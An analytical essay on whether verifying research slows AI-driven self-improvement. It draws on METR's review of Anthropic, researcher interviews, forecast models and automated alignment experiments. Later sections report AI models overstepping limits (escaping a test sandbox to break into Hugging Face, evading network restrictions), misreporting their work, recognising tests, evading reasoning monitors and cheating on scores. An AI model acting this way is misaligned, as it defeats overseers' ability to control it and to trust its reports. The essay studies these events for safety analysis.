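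METR's published numbers are consistent with either side, because the disagreement is about what happens next. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic believes, faster work on checkable problems can sustain recursive self-improvement for a long time. If each further gain depends more on judgment, the parts that AI does not speed up will take a growing share of the time, and the acceleration will fade. A doubled pace is too small to distinguish these two cases. A fivefold pace would be much stronger evidence against a bottleneck, because it would mean the unaccelerated work had taken at most a fifth of the original time.

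A company can also go faster by checking less. Rodriguez worries that faster cycles leave less time to verify that each new model is safe before it helps build the next one. Developers have sometimes withheld a release after tests, but an unreleased model can still speed up research inside the company. METR's estimate of the pace would be the same whether developers spent a year checking carefully or skipping checks, as long as the scores rose equally.

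### A safety threshold that nobody can measure precisely

Anthropic has a practical reason to know whether AI has doubled its rate of progress. Rodriguez explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development.

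In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

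In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, has since read METR's assessment and thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

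A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and writing the risk report more carefully would not have let Anthropic distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Its tests of individual research tasks can't settle the matter either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best of these tests have saturated, and that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk with less conviction than before. The verification problem here affects the decision to take precautions, while the research can continue.

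### What staff report about themselves

In May, METR (2026) had already judged the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, though it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report left out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

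The polls METR saw in the autumn produced much larger numbers. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's uplift is different from the company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same training run. Cotra's calculation from doubled progress gives a similar uplift for researchers, but it depends on the weights she assumed.

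Controlled experiments can also mismeasure how much AI speeds up developers. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second study of software developers, with 10 people from its first study and 47 new ones, all paid $50 an hour. METR warned that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. It also found severe selection effects, which mean that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Self-reports may therefore exaggerate the speed-up, while the available experiments miss some of it.

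Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it doesn't measure the code's quality. Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code that researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if reviewers miss more faults, the true increase is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa discloses that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

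### The cost of checking code and research

Anthropic's June 2026 essay "When AI builds itself" contains the clearest report of a verification bottleneck in practice. As AI wrote more of the code, human review became the constraint. For example, if engineers spent a tenth of their time reviewing code and the amount of code grew eightfold, reviewing it to the same standard would take 80 percent of their time.

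Anthropic responded by having Claude review every change as well. Claude would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents, so it can reduce human reviewers' work but not fully replace them. The review bottleneck evidently did not stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the year that METR studied, possibly because AI made good reviews quicker or because the company accepted weaker ones. Finding out which would require comparing how many faults people discovered after merging code that year and in earlier years.

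On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that in OpenAI's figures on research tasks, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

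How much this slows OpenAI down depends on how long the interventions take. A person who spends 15 minutes helping an agent with a task that would otherwise take them six hours can complete up to 24 times as many tasks, but only up to three times as many if helping takes two hours. Some interventions probably had nothing to do with verification, since a person may step in to grant access to a machine or explain what they wanted. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents failed for lack of help.

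In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure how much of its research AI directs. On this index, the share of research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people still supervise the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

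Extrapolating this trend is risky for two reasons. First, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model that misjudges research could also misjudge who led it. Second, companies usually hand over the work that is easiest to delegate first. If the remaining 74 percent contains most of the research that is hard to verify, the next 26 percentage points will take longer than the first 26.

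Even taken at face value, the index explains only part of METR's result. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. For AI to have brought progress to 1.8 times its old pace, it must also have made the other work considerably faster, which agrees with what staff told METR about assistance. People working with AI are therefore now doing much of that other work faster, perhaps including some that is hard to verify.

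Better records could show whether that is so. The research institute RAND found in October 2026 that AI laboratories publish no systematic data on the subject. Anthropic has said little about how its researchers divide their time between producing ideas and checking them. McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, though he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement of 5 November, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks." That analysis would be much more useful if it included the hours people spend on checking for each change they adopt and the share of adopted changes that they later reverse, both of which are fairly harmless to publish.

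## What surveyed AI researchers and forecasters expect

Because the companies publish so little, several groups have asked AI researchers what they expect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

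Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two of the 25 participants said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The interviews support the weaker claim that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, and Field and colleagues don't count how many participants expected it.

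The definitions also varied. One described exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, while another, attached to the interview questions, described explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". A person could easily accept the first without accepting the second.

### The bottlenecks they named

None of the 14 core questions was about verification. When the interviewers asked whether the path to automated research looked clear, participants mentioned computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Two participants said "validation" was the hard part of coming up with research ideas, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad.

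Two out of 25 is a poor estimate of how many researchers think checking matters, because nobody asked the others about it. Some of those who named computing power may have been thinking of experiments, which are mostly a way of checking ideas. A more useful figure is 15, the number of participants who distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out. They often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Both optimists and sceptics drew this distinction, so they seem to share a mild version of premise 4, though they differ on what it would take for that to change.

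One PhD student thought it would be incredibly difficult for AI to learn to evaluate research ideas. The student reasoned that most ideas are mediocre, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the few extremely valuable ones, and that models tend to learn what is typical. The student still expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models within one or two years. A scientist at a leading company said that human time stops being a major constraint once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do at all until recently.

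Another participant suggested testing whether models get better at judging research ideas in fields they have not trained on, which bears on this disagreement. The results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues' system did better than experts at judging ideas in language processing, but Mule and colleagues' smaller model lost its advantage over GPT-5 outside that field.

### How much the interviews are worth

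Participants' answers depended a lot on where they worked. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail repeatedly, and that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and academics described a culture that rewards criticism and treats talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly cranky. These explanations are all plausible, but they don't help much in deciding who is right about verification.

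The sample is not representative, and Field and colleagues don't claim it is. Ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, and the rest had published or presented on related subjects. A single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted people's positions for the charts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts.

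The 25 participants' opinions are also not fully independent. Several relied on METR's time horizons, and the interviewers asked everyone about the same scenario, *AI 2027*. If the participants' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their opinions is only about as accurate as the average of four independent ones. Interviews like these are useful for finding out which premises people dispute, but agreement among people who rely on the same sources can't establish that a bottleneck exists.

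### Four pictures of automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-and-a-half workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to extremely capable AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

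| Picture | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates a growing share of research, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks | Research speeds up 10 times, then 100, then 1,000 |
| Fizzle | AI automates a growing share, but the results are too small to keep the gains compounding | Highly automated research, with an early plateau |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities, such as devising new research programmes, resist automation | People's work on those activities sets the pace |
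| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

The verification argument is usually a version of the Amdahl picture, with checking as the activity that is hard to automate. But slow checking also fits two of the other pictures. In the explosion picture it is a temporary nuisance, and in the expanding-pie picture people move from checking code to checking experiments and then whole research plans.

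Toner and colleagues give two examples of how people interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could see a lack of general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and assess, so AI will merely reach the next obstacle sooner.

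Anthropic's use of AI to relieve its human code reviewers fits this pattern. The bottleneck may have eased as soon as it appeared, or code review may be an easy case that is weak evidence about research, because a bug is easier to confirm than a research idea.

I think the workshop was right that more data may not settle the dispute, but part of the problem is that neither side says in advance what would change its mind. Toner and colleagues suggest some measurements that would help. One is how much computing power companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. Another is whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, as the expanding-pie picture predicts.

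Benchmarks could help too, but the most important tasks have the fewest. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from software engineering, through running experiments, to forming ideas and setting strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. They warn that there may be little data on these tasks until shortly before AI can do all of them, so sceptics who are wrong might not find out until then.

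### Research taste as a parameter

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, explicitly includes research judgment in its takeoff forecasts. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human. They then ask how long it would take to get an AI that also matches the best human researchers at the rest of AI research.

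They give a 30 percent chance that this step is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. One of their examples is that it's easier to tell whether code passes its tests than whether research contributes substantially to its field. They guess that people working without AI would need about five years to overcome such a barrier. But they estimate that superhuman coders would make software progress five times faster, which would cut five years to one. They expect the multiplier to rise to 25 by the end of the step. Their median for the step, across all the cases they consider, is about four months.

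Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore take premise 4 seriously and still expect a fast takeoff. Their argument is weak because it applies a general speed-up to a specific problem. The fivefold figure comes largely from AI that writes code about 100 times as fast, which might not help much if the barrier is that nobody knows how to score research quality.

The project's model of December 2025 gives research taste a larger role. It defines taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment they select, with the median human researcher at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) doubles. Leaving out constants, software efficiency S then grows at the rate

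growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

where T is research taste, X is the amount of experimentation that coding labour and computing power allow, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training compute and X stay fixed and T grows in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress then accelerates through better taste alone if m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

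Small changes in m can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Eli Lifland's median settings and only taste improving, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long, mostly because the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves is lower. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. If m were about 26 percent higher, the ratio would be 1 instead of 1.2, and each doubling would take as long as the last.

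The full model is less sensitive than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding. It produced accelerating doublings from taste alone in 38 percent of simulations. Lifland then adjusts the results by judgment. For example, he raises the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out automated hardware research and production.

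There is little evidence for the crucial parameter, which is how quickly AI's taste improves. The project estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other metrics. A survey with 12 responses gives some support to the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, but only within the human range, and the model has to extrapolate well beyond it. Without the project's upper limit on taste, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get 50 times as much from each experiment.

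The choice of metrics may also bias the estimate. Skills with a long record of scores are likely to be easy to check, and Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will improve fastest at those. If research taste improves more slowly than those skills, m is too high and takeoff would be slower than the model predicts. So the model shows why research taste matters, but it doesn't provide independent evidence of how fast taste will improve.

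### What forecasters would count as evidence

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

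METR's published results contain no question about bottlenecks, but the conditional forecasts offer indirect evidence. When participants assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, which closed most of the gap. Assuming that AI would beat people on day-long research tasks would not have changed their forecasts much, partly because many already expected it. METR takes this as partial support for using longer tasks to predict whether AI can automate research.

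More surprisingly, both medians stayed low. An AI that beats people at month-long open-ended research has presumably learned to judge its own work fairly well, yet the forecasters still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, so much of their doubt must concern something other than verification. They may have doubted that the acceleration would come by the deadline, or that computing power would grow fast enough, since both groups thought a significant acceleration in its growth unlikely. If computing power and software used to contribute equally to progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must become five times faster for overall progress to become three times faster.

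With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, these medians could easily have been different. METR calls them suggestive.

### Forecasts and the events of 2026

In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland recalls that *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software progress by 1.5 times in early 2026. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would mean software progress there sped up by a factor of 2 to 3. The dates and measures don't match exactly, but *AI 2027*, which many people considered wildly aggressive, seems to have underestimated this speedup.

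In December 2025, by contrast, the project lowered its own estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which moved its forecast for full coding automation about two years later. Part of the revision corrected mistakes, including a bug and a failure to account for diminishing returns. But according to METR's later analysis, Anthropic's progress was already accelerating by then. The CSET workshop and the 25 interviews took place before October 2025, so their participants had not seen this evidence either.

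Self-reports from 2026 vary too much to show how far off the forecasters were. In METR's May survey (2026), participants estimated that the value of their work had changed by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff later reported, but the groups and questions differed. METR also warns that people tend to answer in terms of speed, which typically overstates value. For example, a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the dashboard may matter little to the project.

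Forecasters who underestimated the acceleration may have misjudged how good the models would become at coding, or how much research consists of coding, rather than overestimated the difficulty of checking. The effect of checking would be easier to test if AI companies fully automated coding while people still chose and interpreted the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland predict that software progress will then be five times as fast as without AI. If it stays close to twice as fast, the likely reason would be scarce computing power or slow human judgment, and companies could find out which by giving some teams far more processors.

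## Uneven progress and checks on alignment

People who disagree about verification bottlenecks can still agree that AI will improve more slowly at work that a machine can't check. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months for checkable tasks and every twelve months for others. After two years, AI can complete checkable tasks that are 64 times as long, but other tasks that are only four times as long. Forecasters therefore have to specify which abilities a takeoff forecast covers, because AI could improve explosively at programming while improving steadily at running a business.

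### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Code is the main exception, because programmers put the work itself online.

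A more efficient learning method would not help where no data exist. Reed thinks simulations would not help much either, because AI researchers confined to a data centre could not tell whether their models were improving at a task they did not yet understand. He adds that some of the necessary information exists only once customers choose between real products. He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

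Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects an AI system that improved itself in isolation to get better at tests without improving as much at anything outside the laboratory. This is largely the verification argument applied to the abilities a successor gains instead of the research that produces it. An oracle that could identify which of two models was better at running a company would solve both of the problems he sees with simulation, since the developer could keep the better model.

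As evidence, Reed cites Mechanize, which sells practice environments for AI and describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. If practice at one skill greatly improved the others, he reasons, companies would not need to fix failures one at a time. But they might do so anyway if the environments were worth the price. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing power, so even a modest gain from better data could justify the expense.

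In Transformer's July 2026 article, Reed extends his argument to AI research, which depends on research taste, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Much of the knowledge this takes is in people's heads. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such obstacles to lengthen takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, likewise says that training a model to resist instructions hidden in the data it reads takes experts at such attacks, and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

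The extension is weaker than the original argument, at least for software research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) points out that a developer can watch its AI systems do that research all day, see where they fail and ask its own staff for better examples. Reed himself notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Lack of practice is therefore more likely to hold AI back in other industries than in the software research that would drive an intelligence explosion.

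### Whether skills carry over

The main reply to Reed is that a learning method can work across domains even when a network trained with it does not. Forethought concedes that a network trained on chess does badly at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The Transformer design, developed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore look for a method that learns from as few examples as people do, and then apply it to one job after another. A teenager needs roughly 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, so the necessary data might take only a few months to collect.

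AlphaZero is good evidence that a learning method can carry over from one checkable task to another, but not that it can carry over to tasks where nobody can score the result, because chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. Human learning is a better example, since it evolved among hunters and now works for theoretical physics. Reed answers that researchers can't tell which of two learning methods is more general without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought expects AI researchers to have some real tasks for this, and a few may be enough to expose a method that works only in simulations.

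Evidence is mixed on whether what current models learn in one area carries over to others. Lambert's team found that training data for following instructions also improved performance in mathematics. But the small model that Mule and colleagues trained to predict research results lost its advantage when the subject changed. Forethought also acknowledges that what models learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, still seems to generalise only in a limited way.

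Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data will slow the early part of an intelligence explosion. Current models learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, and no such explanations will exist for a method that an AI system has just invented. Data quality will also be harder to improve once AI surpasses the experts who now write its examples. Forethought still expects progress to accelerate, because these handicaps would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. For example, if each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast, making every doubling 50 percent longer turns a ten-month explosion into a 15-month one.

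The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it instead grew by 50 percent with each step, every doubling would take 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress would slow down. There is reason to expect some growth, because people find it harder to judge examples the further those examples exceed their own ability. Forethought replies that it is easier to set hard problems and verify the answers than to solve the problems. That is true of mathematics and much of programming, but it is disputed for other work.

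Uneven progress could still be dangerous. Breaking into a computer is a checkable skill, since the attack either works or fails. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" in cybersecurity. A model could reach that level while remaining poor at management or science.

### Why alignment is harder to check than capability

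A developer has to judge whether a successor is more capable and whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. MIRI studied the second question as a problem in logic, but developers mostly rely on tests, and tests of capability usually take fewer resources.

A capability test can be small because developers want to know what a model does often. If a model completes half of 100 representative tasks, its true success rate is probably within 10 percentage points of 50 percent. Alignment also concerns what a model does rarely. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a disaster. If each task lasts a day, the test takes a month even with 1,000 copies running at once.

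The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A model might also hide an ability, but a developer that wants a better research assistant will find out from the model's work whether it is better. Good work is much weaker evidence of alignment than of ability, because a misaligned model could do it too.

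In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks which alignment research people can evaluate well enough to hand over to AI. He is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can check. For example, a team can plant sabotage in a program and count how often an AI monitor catches it. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research", which would include judging whether a safety argument about today's models will still hold for a much smarter one. In a talk, he describes a "one-two punch" in which AI first does a huge amount of the checkable research, and developers then use the results, such as better ways to supervise AI, to automate the conceptual research safely.

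One commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, and someone had to interpret them. Carlsmith grants that experiments need interpretation, but thinks researchers can keep testing their interpretations against new results. His plan also depends on whether a way of supervising AI that works on problems with known answers still works on problems where people can't recognise a wrong answer.

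Even if the plan succeeds, alignment research may fall behind capabilities research. In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, and he considers restraint in developing capabilities extremely important.

### Automating the checkable part

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI can do alignment research that has a score. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, and the automated researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to reduce ten failures in small open models:

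- agreeing with a user's false beliefs;
- complying with harmful requests in disguise;
- obeying instructions hidden in data;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making unsupported claims;
- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a proxy for the goal;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one by training a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, as in Song and colleagues' relative gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes neglecting any one benchmark. Shares of 40, 40 and 10 percent give a geometric mean of 25 percent, and a single share of zero makes the mean zero.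 A separate program graded the methods and disqualified any that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of a set of longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. Methods that the agents had optimised on only one benchmark did not transfer in this way. This is some of the better evidence on transfer, but it covers transfer between different tests of the same failure, which is a much shorter step than going from programming to running a company.

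Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents also had many more attempts, roughly 150 for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. Under the selection formula, if the agents' and researchers' ideas came from the same normal distribution and the scores were perfect, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The result therefore shows much more about the benefit of an easily repeated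 test than about who has better ideas.

In a fairer comparison, 30 runs started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so human research taste made no detectable difference when the score was clear.

In the experiment closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help align a stronger one, contrary to a strict reading of premise 3. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for the same audit used to score the result.

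Scores omit failures that nobody has thought to measure, including those too rare or minor in earlier models to deserve a benchmark. Scoring also favours work on failures that appear quickly, because agents can test more methods. An agent that tests a method in 30 minutes can make up to 96 attempts in 48 hours, but only one if the failure appears after two days of work. For this reason, Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They did not test whether their gains survive extensive further training. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score, but it might have missed agents that tried harder to evade it.

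*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how alignment research could go wrong when it has no clear score. If the research finds no solution, the developer at least knows that it has failed and can wait. It is worse if the research produces a persuasive safety assessment with a serious error that neither people nor AI notice, because the developer would then go ahead with a misaligned successor, confident that it had done the necessary checks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

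### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of the model's alignment test results. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it was also more likely to continue without permission, use outside tools when this was unsafe and misreport what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The case fits the view that alignment can worsen while capability improves, and OpenAI's tests were good enough to detect this.

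OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model after cancelling the launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The earlier model would have appeared in October, so users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new one, depending on the exact date.

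GPT-6.2 Astra's safety results were not clearly better than those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two did about equally well on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Zvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. At the least, an equal score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more likely to recognise the test. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the evidence of alignment became weaker while the model became more useful for building successors.

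Pauses in training affect takeoff speed more directly than a withheld release does. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. It now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use Astra or similar models, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

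The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a different research model got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, used AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the faults they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

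OpenAI chose to wait eleven days before resuming frontier AI training, though a full check might have taken longer. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

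Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic still insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

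On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead describes a pause in general releases. The difference matters because only a delay in training keeps the model from helping Anthropic's own researchers.

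Six weeks is a short delay. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would prevent about a third of a doubling, and delaying one training run stops only part of that progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. The withdrawn pledge is a reason not to count on such a policy lasting, especially if a rival pulls ahead.

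A check slows a developer only if the developer waits for the result. For capabilities, starting the next generation early can be sensible, because the developer can usually discard a change that doesn't work. Misalignment may be harder to undo, because by the time the result of an alignment check arrives, the model may have written its successor's training data and monitoring code.

The longer alignment checks take compared with the rest of the work, the more a developer gains by not waiting for them. A severe verification bottleneck in alignment might therefore not slow takeoff, but instead leave developers knowing less about the systems they are building.
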